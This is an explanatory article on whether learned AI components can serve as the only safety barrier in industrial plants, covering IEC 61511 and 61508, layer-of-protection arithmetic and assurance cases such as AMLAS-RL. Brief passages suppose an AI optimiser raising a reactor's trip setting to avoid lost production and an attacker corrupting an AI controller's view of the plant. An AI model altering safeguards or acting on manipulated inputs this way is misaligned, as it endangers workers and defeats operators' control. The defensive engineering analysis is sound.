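# AI systems as the only safety control in industrial processes: how they fail and how to test them

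## Safety barriers in industrial plants and the roles AI can take

A hazardous industrial process, such as a chemical reactor or a gas compressor, normally has several barriers between it and the people nearby. Engineers choose barriers that work in different ways, so that a single fault does not cause an accident. Artificial intelligence is entering these plants as learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training data rather than explicit rules. Most of them predict, advise or optimise, but some could act as barriers. A learned component becomes a *sole safety control* when no other barrier would prevent harm if it failed. Process engineers have a standard way to work out how reliable it would then have to be, based on what the missing barriers would have done.

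### Control and protection

A plant normally has one set of equipment for keeping production on target and another for stopping accidents. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes the two by their limits in *Control systems*, a guidance page for major-hazard sites. Control means keeping the process within its normal operating limits during start-up, steady running and disturbances. Protection concerns the safe operating limits, the values of variables such as temperature, pressure and level beyond which a process may become hazardous. The two main forms of protection are trips and interlocks. A trip shuts the equipment down when it detects that the process is heading past a safe limit. An interlock blocks commands, from a person or the control system, that could create a hazard.

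The separation matters because control systems themselves cause dangerous upsets. IEC 61511 is the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reprints its first edition, from 2003. Under that edition, an analyst must assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at least 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about 0.09 times a year. Designers who want control and protection to share a sensor or a valve must first confirm that the overall risk is acceptable, since a fault in the shared part can upset the process and disable the protection at once.

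### The layers around a reactor

A single reactor can show how safety barriers are layered. The reaction inside it releases heat, which cooling water carries away. The reactor normally runs at 80 °C and has a safe limit of 95 °C. If the cooling fails, the contents warm by at most 2 °C a minute, so the reactor takes at least 7.5 minutes to reach the limit. Above 95 °C, the reaction may run away and the pressure may burst the vessel. All figures for this reactor are invented for illustration.

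The innermost layer is the design of the process. Making the same product with less material in the vessel, or through a reaction that gives off less heat, removes a hazard that instruments would otherwise have to manage. The first edition of IEC 61511 gives such design priority in most situations. According to the consultancy Primatech's white paper *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), the second edition adds that such design is sometimes impossible or impractical.

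The ordinary control system comes next and opens the cooling valve as the temperature rises. If that fails, an alarm sounds at, say, 85 °C and an operator steps in, perhaps by starting a standby pump. At 90 °C, a separate sensor, logic unit and valve, together called a safety instrumented system, automatically cut off the feed to the reactor. If the temperature climbs anyway and pressure builds, a spring-loaded relief valve opens and vents the vessel without electricity or software. The outermost barriers are containment walls, the plant's evacuation procedures and emergency broadcasts to the neighbourhood, which can only limit the harm from a release that has already happened.

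The training slides in Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* list four conditions that a precaution must meet to count as a protection layer. It must be designed for the hazard in question, work independently of the event's cause and of the other barriers, cut the risk at least tenfold, and be something staff can check. Operator training and preventive maintenance are useful but do not count as protection layers.

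### Safety functions, safe states and the time available

A safety function is an action that brings a process to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazard arises. One safety function for the reactor is to cut off the feed when the temperature reaches 90 °C. A demand is an occasion when the process needs the function, so every cooling failure that the operator does not correct is a demand on the shutdown.

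The safe state is often passive, with the valves closed and the power off. HSE contrasts this with processes that need continued action, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that slows the reaction. These actions depend heavily on power, water and other supplies, and the failure of one supply can disable several barriers at once. The example assumes the easier case, in which the reaction dies away once the feed stops.

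A barrier also has to act in time. Process safety time is the interval between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a short entry from an industrial equipment users' association, adds that the shutdown should be fast enough even in the worst case. On Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the IEC 61511 committee called the term "a confusing concept" that people often use wrongly. For the reactor, the simplest cautious reading is 7.5 minutes, the time it takes to reach the safe limit, although the vessel would burst somewhat later.

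Only part of that time is available to the shutdown. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, divides process safety time into the time before the process reaches the trip point and the time left for the safety function to respond. With a trip at 90 °C and the fastest heating, the reactor takes five minutes to reach the trip point. In the remaining two and a half minutes, the sensor must register the temperature, the logic must run, the valve must close and the heating must stop. A learned component that needed a minute of data to recognise a cooling failure would use up a large part of that time.

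### How often a barrier fails

Engineers measure a barrier by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when it is needed. A PFD of 0.01 means one failure in a hundred demands. Many failures stay hidden until a test or a demand reveals them. Suppose a shutdown valve sticks open on average once in 50 years, and staff test it every year. Each time it sticks, it stays stuck for an average of about six months before a test reveals the fault, so it is out of action 1 per cent of the time and its PFD is 0.01. More frequent tests would lower the PFD. A shutdown system can also fail harmlessly by stopping the plant when nothing is wrong, but the PFD does not count these false trips.

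The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to their PFD. The last column gives one divided by the PFD, which is the factor by which the function reduces the frequency of accidents.

| Level | PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
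| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

These bands apply to functions that operate only on demand. For functions that operate continuously, the standard uses a second scale, measured in dangerous failures per hour, from 10⁻⁵ at the least strict end of SIL 1 to 10⁻⁹ at the strictest end of SIL 4. HSE sets the boundary between occasional and frequent demands at one per year.

A PFD belongs to the whole chain from sensor to valve. If any link fails, the function fails, so the links' probabilities roughly add up, and even a perfect AI model wired to a valve with a PFD of 0.01 gives a shutdown no better than 0.01. A PFD also suits random failures better than systematic ones. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of IEC 61511 distinguishes random hardware failures, which engineers can count and predict, from systematic failures, which come from a flaw in specification, design or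 software and are hard to predict statistically. A learned component can fail even when all its hardware works, because the plant has moved outside the component's validated envelope, the conditions in which it has been shown to work. A PFD also averages over demands that arise by chance, so it doesn't measure how a system performs when an attacker chooses the demand. This is the reason for physical adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail by altering real objects, sensors or surroundings.

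### The arithmetic of layers

The usual method for deciding how much protection a hazard needs is layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA*, dates its general use from a textbook of 2001. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the calculation for a single initiating event:

accident rate = rate of the initiating event × PFD of barrier 1 × PFD of barrier 2 × …

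The analyst compares the result with a tolerable rate, and any gap between the two sets the target for a further barrier.

For the reactor, cooling fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and the tolerable accident rate is 0.00001 a year, or one in 100,000 years. Neither number is exotic. The Purdue University slides use 0.1 a year as the typical rate for a failed pump or control loop, and 0.00001 a year as the target for an accident that kills one person. They also credit an operator's response to an alarm with a PFD of 0.1 and a spring-loaded relief valve in clean service with 0.01. With both in place, the rate before any automatic shutdown is

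0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

which is ten times too high. The shutdown therefore needs a PFD of only 0.1, at the threshold of SIL 1.

If an AI system performs the shutdown and the operator and the relief valve are gone, the AI system has to reduce the frequency from 0.1 to 0.00001 a year by itself, which requires a PFD of 0.0001. It can fail in at most one demand out of 10,000, whereas the conventional shutdown could fail in one out of ten.

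| Barriers after a cooling failure | PFD that the shutdown needs |
|---|---|
| Operator, relief valve and shutdown | 0.1 |
| Relief valve and shutdown | 0.01 |
| Operator and shutdown | 0.001 |
| Shutdown alone | 0.0001 |

If the AI system's real PFD is 0.01 and there is no other barrier, the accident rate is 0.001 a year, which is 100 times the tolerable rate. With a working relief valve behind it, the same AI system would meet the target exactly. Whether the AI system is reliable enough therefore depends on the plant's other barriers.

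A PFD of 0.0001 is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, a level engineers are reluctant to aim for even with conventional systems. Under the first edition of IEC 61511, designers were to avoid single SIL 4 functions where reasonably practicable and consider changing the process or adding protection layers instead. According to Primatech, the second edition dropped the special requirements for SIL 4 because of a prevailing view that the process industries should not use such functions at all, as the level is too hard to reach and maintain.

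The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is independence. Jahanian points out that the multiplication is valid only if the barriers are independent of one another and of the initiating event. A common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables two or more barriers, makes the true accident rate higher than the calculated product. For the same reason, the second edition of IEC 61511 limits the credit given to an ordinary control system as a protection layer. The credited risk reduction can be no more than a factor of ten, and the system can count as no more than one such layer if it started the event itself.

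The other assumption is that each barrier has time to work, which is doubtful for the reactor's operator. The Purdue slides allow a PFD of 0.1 for the operator only with about 20 minutes to respond, a clear alarm, a permanently staffed control room and a trained procedure. At the fastest heating rate, the operator has 7.5 minutes in total, and an alarm at 85 °C would leave five. A strict analyst would give the operator no credit, and the conventional shutdown would then need a PFD of 0.01. The example keeps the credit by assuming that most cooling failures are partial and heat the reactor much more slowly than the worst one. Even with more time, operators provide only modest protection. HSE considers a PFD of 0.1 typical for a well-designed system and 0.01 the best that exceptional care may achieve. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* puts alarms with a claimed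 PFD below 0.1 in a separate class.

### Adviser, controller, protector

An AI system can enter this picture in three roles, and each one changes a different term in the calculation.

As an *adviser*, an AI system predicts faults, interprets alarms or recommends actions, and a person decides what to do. Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, writes in the essay *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* that this is the usual arrangement today, and describes the human as the final barrier between the recommendation and the consequence. Advice still affects the risk calculation. If operators come to rely on an AI system to rank their alarms and it ranks the cooling alarm low, the operator's probability of failure on demand (PFD) may rise from 0.1 towards 1. Even with the valves unchanged, the reactor's accident rate would then rise up to tenfold.

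As a *controller*, the AI system adjusts set points, valves or operating sequences directly, so its mistakes add to the rate of initiating events. If an AI controller upset the reactor's cooling 0.1 times a year on top of existing failures, demands on the barriers would double, and so would accidents, though the barriers would still stop all but a tiny share of demands from becoming accidents. Koelemij argues that the risk comes more from an AI system's authority than from its capability, because even a system that understands reactors thoroughly need not be dangerous until it can change how one runs.

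As a *protector*, the AI system performs a safety function. It detects the cooling failure and cuts the feed, or it stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close. In this role, its failures count toward the probability of failure on demand (PFD). In the presentation *AI and Functional safety*, the Norwegian safety researchers Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) foresaw AI inside a safety instrumented function only "in rare cases". They saw more immediate use for it in preparing hazard analyses and classifying equipment failures.

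The standards bodies ISO and IEC make a similar distinction in their technical report TR 5469, which Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints. Its highest usage level, A1, covers the protector role, in which AI inside a safety-related system can take decisions automatically. Level A2 covers AI inside such a system that cannot, for example a diagnostic tool. Two B levels apply to AI that engineers use only during development. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often demands on it occur. Most advisers and controllers belong there. Level D covers AI that is segregated enough to have no effect on the safety function. An AI shutdown added to a plant whose other barriers already meet the target also counts as level C, because the risk would remain acceptable if the shutdown failed.

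Level D is harder to reach than it sounds. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, gives the example of a sensor network that uses AI to recognise patterns. The network performs no safety function, but a conventional safety system that takes its readings inherits its errors.

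### When the AI is the only barrier

The clearest case is the reactor with no operator or relief valve to back up the AI system. A plant may be designed this way, or its owner may gradually remove barriers that seem redundant because the AI system has a good record. The AI system can also be the only working barrier when the plant's drawings still show others. A relief valve that is too small for a runaway reaction cannot protect against one. An operator cannot catch the AI system's errors if they see the process only through its display, or if they have two minutes for a task that takes ten.

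Relying solely on electronics for safety has a precedent without AI. HSE describes high integrity protective systems, in which an electronic system is the main means of reducing risk and works continuously or under frequent demand. HSE accepts that these systems exist, but still expects their owners to look for inherently safer designs and diverse backups, such as relief valves, and to prefer simple technology to complex technology.

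The most demanding case is a single AI system that both controls the process and protects it. With a separate protection system, people are hurt only if the cooling fails and the protection system also fails on that demand. In a combined system one fault can cause both failures, because the error that drives the temperature up may also keep the system from detecting the rise. IEC 61511 calls the first situation demand mode and the second continuous mode, in which a dangerous failure leads to the hazard without any further failure. PFD is then the wrong measure for the AI system's own errors. If there is no other safeguard, its rate of dangerous failures is itself an accident rate, which for the reactor must stay below 0.00001 a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ an hour. HSE gives 10⁻⁹ an hour as the lowest rate that anyone can claim for a high integrity system. An ordinary control system, at the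 0.09 failures a year that IEC 61511 allows an analyst to assume, would exceed the limit by a factor of nearly 9,000. The combined system would also have to catch cooling failures from other causes, such as a dead pump, with a PFD below 0.0001.

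## The case for keeping AI out of the protective layer

Long before machine learning, process engineers settled on the rule that a controller must not be its own last barrier. A system that both controls a process and protects it breaks this rule. The rule assumes that every actor can be wrong, including operators, sensors, ordinary programs and AI systems, and Koelemij bases the case against AI in the protective layer on this assumption. AI developers try to make a system trustworthy, while process safety engineers ask what keeps the plant safe if the system can't be trusted.

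Koelemij classifies most AI safeguards as behavioural controls. Safety training, output filters and monitoring make a bad decision less likely, but the system can still make one. Process engineers prefer measures that work whatever the controller does, such as keeping less material in the vessel.

### Authority over the trip

If the risk comes from an AI system's authority, engineers have to decide exactly what the system may change. Koelemij would let it optimise, advise and coordinate. It could also support control, provided that engineers bound, monitor and validate its authority and operators can override it. Koelemij would not let it change trip settings, modify shutdown logic, suppress a safety function or bypass a safeguard.

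The example reactor shows why trip settings are on that list. With the trip set at 90 °C, the shutdown has two and a half minutes to work at the fastest heating rate. If an AI optimiser with access to the setting raised it to 94 °C to avoid lost production, the shutdown would have 30 seconds. Every component would still work and the drawings would still show the barrier, but a valve that takes a minute to close would close too late.

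Koelemij also argues for separation because attackers can manipulate an AI controller. The controller acts on a digital picture of the plant, and an attacker who corrupts that picture, or the controller's objective, can make it move the process towards danger in small steps that each look reasonable. A separate trip with its own sensor only has to register 90 °C, so it can work without detecting the attack. Koelemij argues from engineering principle and offers no incident records or failure rates for AI controllers.

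IEC 61511 applies the same rule conditionally. If owners do not build the ordinary control system to the standard's requirements, they must keep it separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the shutdown system. If one device performs both safety and ordinary functions, any hardware or software in it that could impair the safety function counts as part of the safety system. An optimiser that can rewrite trip settings would fall under that rule. The 2016 edition, amended in 2017, is still current (IEC, 2026).

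The second edition's cap on credit for ordinary control systems also applies to a learned component running inside the reactor's control system, which could earn a risk reduction of ten at most, however well it performed in tests. As the only barrier, it would leave a calculated accident rate of 0.01 a year, 1,000 times the tolerable rate. Independent reviewers also check whether safety functions are separate from other functions. The first item on the sample review checklist in Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university course text, is whether designers have segregated them in both hardware and software.

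### The warehouse version

Michael Bearman applies the rule to mobile robots in *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, published in EHS Today in July 2026. He is chief administrative and safety officer at the robot maker Vecna Robotics, according to the business media site MarketScale. Bearman would let AI choose a robot's route around congestion but not decide whether the robot stops before it reaches a worker. A separate system with defined, verifiable logic would make that decision by monitoring distance, speed and sensor thresholds. It would have to stop a 3,000-pound vehicle even when the navigation software has misread the scene.

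Bearman describes a 2018 accident at a New Jersey fulfilment centre, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot had done what its designers intended, but its safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying. Separating that system from the navigation software would not have helped, because the gap was in the hazard analysis. Bearman therefore uses the case to argue for a risk assessment at every site.

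The scheme also depends on the machine being safe once it stops. A wheeled robot that loses power stays where it is, but a two-legged one, which may weigh 150 pounds, falls on whatever is beside it. Cutting the power doesn't make a two-legged robot safe, so a simple independent layer offers much less protection. Bearman thinks mature safety standards for humanoid robots are still years away.

### The advice of nine security agencies

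Nine security agencies from seven countries address this question in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their strongest statement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.

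The agencies give several reasons for keeping AI out of the protective layer. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and a language model can present operators with invented data. Models also drift, losing accuracy when production changes and the incoming data no longer resemble the training data. Opaque models are hard to correct or audit, and the agencies say it is an open question whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use. Operators who depend on AI may also overlook problems it fails to detect and lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

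The advice from CISA and its partners is narrower than its strongest sentence suggests. That sentence names language models, which the agencies expect to find mainly in business networks, away from process equipment. Their examples of AI in local controllers include small predictive models that help with "maintaining a known safe state", which is close to a safety function. Their definition of AI also covers some kinds of conventional shutdown systems, so they can hardly mean that no AI may ever make a safety decision. For learned components in general, they recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop, testing in stages before deployment, and having a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation. They describe these recommendations as voluntary and publish no failure rates to support them.

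### What IEC 61508 permits

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industries. Engineers who believe that AI is forbidden in safety functions are usually thinking of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. Lundteigen writes that this edition "does not permit" AI.

The actual entry is milder. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, the software part of the standard rates AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. Lundteigen's own account is that designers may still use a technique with that rating if they justify it. The entry may also be narrower than its reputation. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469, its full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it is one row in a table of software design techniques. It is open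 to interpretation whether the entry applies to a neural network that detects overheating.

The standard's requirements for all safety software are the larger obstacle. A second Analog Devices post lists 16 properties that the 2010 edition requires, including simplicity, predictability and verifiability. Lundteigen's case against AI relies on such properties, so it would hold even if the row on AI were removed.

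A third edition is nearly finished. IEC (2026) still lists Part 1 as in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. The new scope clarifies the position of AI by sorting software into technology classes taken from TR 5469. Existing safety standards are enough to develop and review class I software. They are not enough for class II software, but engineers can identify further methods that fill the gap. No known set of methods fills the gap for class III software.

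The draft scope of *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, on the consultation page of Britain's standards body, BSI, covers class I AI techniques. It covers class II techniques in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it mentions only the hardware that runs the software. If the final text keeps this wording, classes I and II will gain a recognised route into safety functions, but class III, the least understood, will not.

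The future of the "not recommended" entry is less clear. TR 5469 described it as under review, but none of the ten main changes that IEC (2026) lists for the software part mentions AI. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultancy's blog post, predicts that the main parts will become official in 2027, with some provision for non-deterministic algorithms but little detail. The post suggests that the subject will be ready at about the time a reliable app can tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

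### Which objections are about learning

Much of this case would apply to any complicated program. The separation rule predates learned components in industrial control, and a hand-written optimiser with access to the trip settings would be just as dangerous as a neural network. The demand for simplicity also applies to conventional software. Lundteigen reports that one manufacturer's safety controllers do not allow loops in one of their programming languages, which would rule out most ordinary software.

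The standard allows complex devices but has stricter rules for those whose failure behaviour engineers cannot fully know, a group that usually includes programmable controllers. For example, if 75 per cent of a sensor's failures are either safe or detected, and the sensor is simple and well understood, designers may use a single one at SIL 2. If the sensor is complex, they may use a single one only at SIL 1, and must add a second to reach SIL 2. Duplication guards against hardware faults but does little for a trained model, because two identical copies make the same mistake.

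The objection that AI is unpredictable combines two problems. The first is that an AI system may not be deterministic, as Koelemij wants protection to be. Language models usually aren't because, as CISA notes, their developers build in randomness. A small neural network can be deterministic once its training has ended, giving the same output every time for the same readings. The second problem is that nobody can reliably predict even that network's output for untested readings.

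Other objections apply specifically to learned components. An engineer can write "close the feed valve at 90 °C" and check a program against that sentence. For a learned component, as Lundteigen points out, the specification is only implicit in the training data, so there is no such sentence to check it against. An annex to the Bureau of Indian Standards text goes through the techniques of IEC 61508 one by one. Most still apply, including black-box testing, response-time checks and fault trees. Coding rules work for the software libraries around a model but are very hard to apply to the model itself, and formal proof is feasible only for portions of the system.

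Training data are another difficulty. TR 5469 warns that learning can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions, the ones a shutdown exists for. The example reactor loses its cooling once in ten years, so a decade of its records would contain about one such failure. Simulated failures can add more, but the model's reliability then depends on the simulation's accuracy.

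Plant changes can also make a fixed trip wrong. A trip set at 90 °C is too high for a new recipe that becomes unstable at 85 °C. But an engineer who knows the recipe can see that the setting is wrong, whereas nobody can find the equivalent error by reading a network's weights.

These distinctions matter for a learned detector that has its own sensor and valve, no longer learns, and can only stop the feed. It satisfies the separation rule, and its authority is as narrow as that of a conventional trip. To exclude it, Koelemij has to rely on the objections about specification and testing. Those are serious, but better methods could weaken them. It would still be unwise to make a controller its own last barrier, however much AI improved.

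### What a ban gives up

The main objection to a blanket ban is that it would also exclude barriers that reduce risk. Lundteigen concedes that designers might train an AI system to cover more situations than they first considered. Suppose the reactor's operator, relief valve and conventional shutdown together just meet the target of 0.00001 accidents a year. Adding a fully independent machine-learning detector that worked in nine demands out of ten would cut the rate to 0.000001. Refusing the detector because nobody can certify its reliability would leave the accident rate ten times higher.

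Supporters of the ban can reply that the detector may still be added as an extra layer, as long as the risk calculation takes no credit for it. The calculation then assigns it a PFD of 1, as if it always failed, and the conventional barriers have to meet the target without it. Even the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 allows something similar. Analog Devices quotes a passage under which AI may support supervisory actions "in diverse channels of a system", meaning channels that work in different ways. The detector may be wired to stop the feed, but it must have no means of blocking or delaying the conventional shutdown.

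An uncredited layer still has drawbacks. If the detector falsely tripped the reactor twice a year, there would be 20 false trips for every real cooling failure. The agencies warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to safety incidents. The owner also has to pay for the detector on top of a full set of conventional barriers, so they have little financial reason to install it and will always be tempted to claim credit for it later.

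Using AI as an extra detector that gets no credit in the risk calculation works only where conventional barriers can meet the risk target on their own. Where they can't, adding the detector doesn't lower the calculated risk, so anyone who still wants to keep AI out of the protective layer must redesign the process or refuse to run it.

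## The case for certifying AI as a safety function

An owner who cannot meet a risk target with conventional barriers, and does not want to redesign the process, can run the plant only by counting the AI system's risk reduction toward that target. Supporters of certification think a learned component can legitimately perform a safety function if its developers produce good enough evidence about how they built it, which data they used and how it performed in tests.

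In the mailing-list post *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the German sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes that anyone defending the use of AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk. One day, engineers may instead have to explain why they left out an AI system that would have prevented an accident. Some of Kindermann's colleagues think that day will never come, and others think it has already come for simple applications with few inputs. Even for functions below SIL 1, Kindermann would ask developers for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept is valid.

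### What TR 5469 treats as assurable

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the main attempt to set out when such evidence could be enough. The Indian edition, BIS's *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), covers three uses of AI: performing a safety function, helping engineers design one, and controlling equipment from which a conventional safety function protects people. It then combines usage levels, which describe how closely the AI is tied to the safety function, with technology classes, which describe how well existing methods can deal with the AI.

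| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C: AI is part of the safety function, helps to develop it or can affect it indirectly | Existing safety standards | Existing standards plus further requirements chosen for the application | No adequate methods known |
| D: AI has no effect on the safety function | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards |

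A learned shutdown for the example reactor is at level A1, so engineers could assure it if it belongs to class I or II. Class III is a problem even for advisory systems at level C. A language model that ranks alarms probably belongs to class III, and if so, the report offers no adequate methods for assuring it.

Levels A1 to C also require that the model learn only during development. A component that keeps learning in the plant moves away from its tested behaviour, so the report allows it only at level D.

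A model can learn from data without falling into a difficult class. Suppose engineers fit a formula with three coefficients that predicts the reactor's temperature from the feed rate and the coolant flow. They can compare each coefficient with what they know about heat transfer, and under BIS's text they could treat the formula as class I once they have verified the result. They can't check a deep neural network with thousands of weights this way, so it probably belongs to class II or III. The software libraries that run it can still be class I, so one product may contain elements from several classes.

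The boundary between class II and class III matters in most of the interesting cases, but it isn't sharp. Whether extra methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction depends on the application as well as the model. The same network might be class II for a reactor that requires a PFD of 0.1 and class III for one that requires 0.0001.

To find those extra methods, engineers look separately at how they collect data, how the model learns from it and how the model turns new readings into outputs. For each stage, they list the properties they want, choose methods to achieve them and set criteria for accepting the result. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on a draft of the report, gives verifiability as an example of such a property, which raises the questions of how to assess the network's performance and how to tell when verification is complete.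 For a camera, the criteria might be error rates per pixel, per image and per sequence of images.

Safety also depends on the architecture around the model. According to Egawa and Mariani, designers can switch to a conventional back-up when they detect trouble, or use a supervisor to keep the AI system within known safe limits. If neither is possible, the draft calls for several learned components that vote on the output, with a safety margin. Voting is the main option when the AI system is the only safety control. Different teams would build the components with different training data, labelling rules and sensors to make shared mistakes less likely.

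Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that the report describes AI too narrowly. Ladkin reads it as treating the learned part as an oracle that ordinary software consults for a prediction. An adaptive controller sends commands to equipment, and the equipment's response becomes its next input. The published text differs from the wording Ladkin quotes, but according to a note in it, the main diagram omits feedback loops in which AI changes the real-world situation. This omission matters little for a detector that can only stop the reactor's feed, but much more for a single AI system that both runs the reactor and protects it.

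### The unfinished successor

TR 5469 contains no requirements, although Ladkin points out that courts may still treat it as a guide to good practice. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and worked examples in Part 3. According to the original proposal on BSI's website, the series is needed because general functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together.

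It was still unfinished in the spring of 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April, according to Serbia's standards institute. In May, *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026), by the secretary of the IEC committee on industrial automation, listed all three parts as in progress. The German standards body DIN's project page describes Part 1 as a document to use together with existing functional safety standards. A learned shutdown would therefore have to satisfy IEC 61508 or IEC 61511 as well as the new requirements.

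Road vehicles are further ahead, with a dedicated AI safety document, ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a learned component that estimates a battery's charge. Engineers derive the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and if they find problems with the component, they may revise the requirements or the surrounding design.

### Building an assurance case

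An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building an assurance case for a component that learns from a fixed set of examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The extension, AMLAS-RL, has the same six stages. The paper demonstrates it on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, limit its time in hazardous zones and avoid an obstacle. The vehicle is very different from a chemical plant, but the example includes test results for every requirement.

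In the first stage, scoping, engineers describe the system, its surroundings and the learned component's job, and derive safety requirements from a hazard analysis. The requirements for the vehicle are that it must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps of a mission in hazardous zones, and collide in no more than 10 per cent of missions. For the reactor, the requirement might be to cut the feed in time to keep the temperature below 95 °C.

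Next, engineers translate the system's requirements into requirements for the learned component. The reactor's detector might have to recognise a total loss of cooling within 60 seconds. Because the vehicle's controller has complete command of the vehicle, Imrie and colleagues apply the system's requirements to the controller unchanged.

The third stage of AMLAS covers whether the data are relevant to the place of use, accurate, balanced and complete. The reactor's detector would need readings from the same type of sensor as the plant's, correctly labelled failures, enough failures to learn from, and examples from start-up as well as steady running. A reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, usually in a simulator, so AMLAS-RL applies the four criteria to the simulator and the way it is used. It also replaces the usual datasets with plans for training, internal testing and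 verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see while they work.

The developers then trained the vehicle's controller, a model that receives 48 distance readings and sets the speed of two wheels. In training, it earned a reward for getting closer to the goal, and lost 0.1 for each step in a hazardous zone and 10 for a collision. Such a reward can produce unwanted behaviour. For example, the vehicle might score well by always driving in reverse, which could endanger its load. In 1,000 trials after training, the vehicle reached its goal 60.2 per cent of the time, and the developers passed the model on for verification.

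The verification team ran 500 missions with random starting positions and 250 that began close to the obstacle. It also used 5,000 further trials to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour. The vehicle appeared to meet its requirements in both the random missions and the model. But in the missions that began close to the obstacle, it reached its goal only 57.6 per cent of the time and spent an average of 23.48 steps in hazardous zones. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should return to the data stage and revise its plans.

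The vehicle therefore never reached deployment, the last stage, in which engineers would have tested the controller inside the complete system and logged its errors. If the vehicle still entered hazardous zones or crashed, they might have added a mechanism that replaces a dangerous command with a predefined safe one. This would shift part of the safety claim from the learned component to conventional software.

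### How one claim holds together

The collision requirement shows how a claim depends on evidence and assumptions.

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicle collides in at most 10 per cent of missions |
| Evidence | It collided in 27 of 500 random missions, or 5.4 per cent |
| Inference | Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 4 and 8 per cent |
| Assumptions | Real missions start from similarly random positions, the simulator matches reality, and nobody changes the controller after the test |

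If an assumption fails, the test results remain correct but no longer support the claim. Suppose a depot always parks the vehicle beside an obstacle. Only the 250 missions that started near an obstacle would then be relevant, and 19 of those ended in a collision. The true collision rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 12 per cent, so the tests would no longer show that the vehicle meets the limit. The assumption about the simulator is harmless here because the vehicle exists only in simulation, but for a physical machine or a reactor it would need separate evidence. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

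The arguments for the other two requirements are weaker. A score of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 trials does not prove that the true rate is above 60 per cent, since a controller with a true rate of 59 per cent would pass the same test about one time in four. The limit of 20 steps in hazardous zones applies to each mission, but the published results are averages, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even if the average is 15.5. The paper's formulas for the mathematical check also swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As printed, they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions, although the results suggest that the mistake is only in the write-up.

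These flaws support the case for certification to some extent. A reviewer can find them because the method requires developers to write down each requirement, test and assumption. If the developers had stated only that the vehicle had passed its tests, the flaws would have stayed hidden.

### Whether good records limit failures

Critics reply that developers can complete every stage and file every document without learning how often the component will fail. Ladkin (2022), in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, another mailing-list post, cites work by a Cambridge group around the security researcher Ross Anderson. The group showed that networks trained on the same data in a different order can behave differently. Two networks could therefore have almost identical development records but fail in different situations. Belliardi adds that probabilistic behaviour makes the risk hard to quantify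 and that engineers may be unable to reproduce an incident.

Supporters have a good answer to the point about training order, which is that the assurance case covers a particular trained network as well as the process used to train it. Once developers freeze the weights, the network they install is the one they tested. In the vehicle example, tests of the finished controller revealed the problem.

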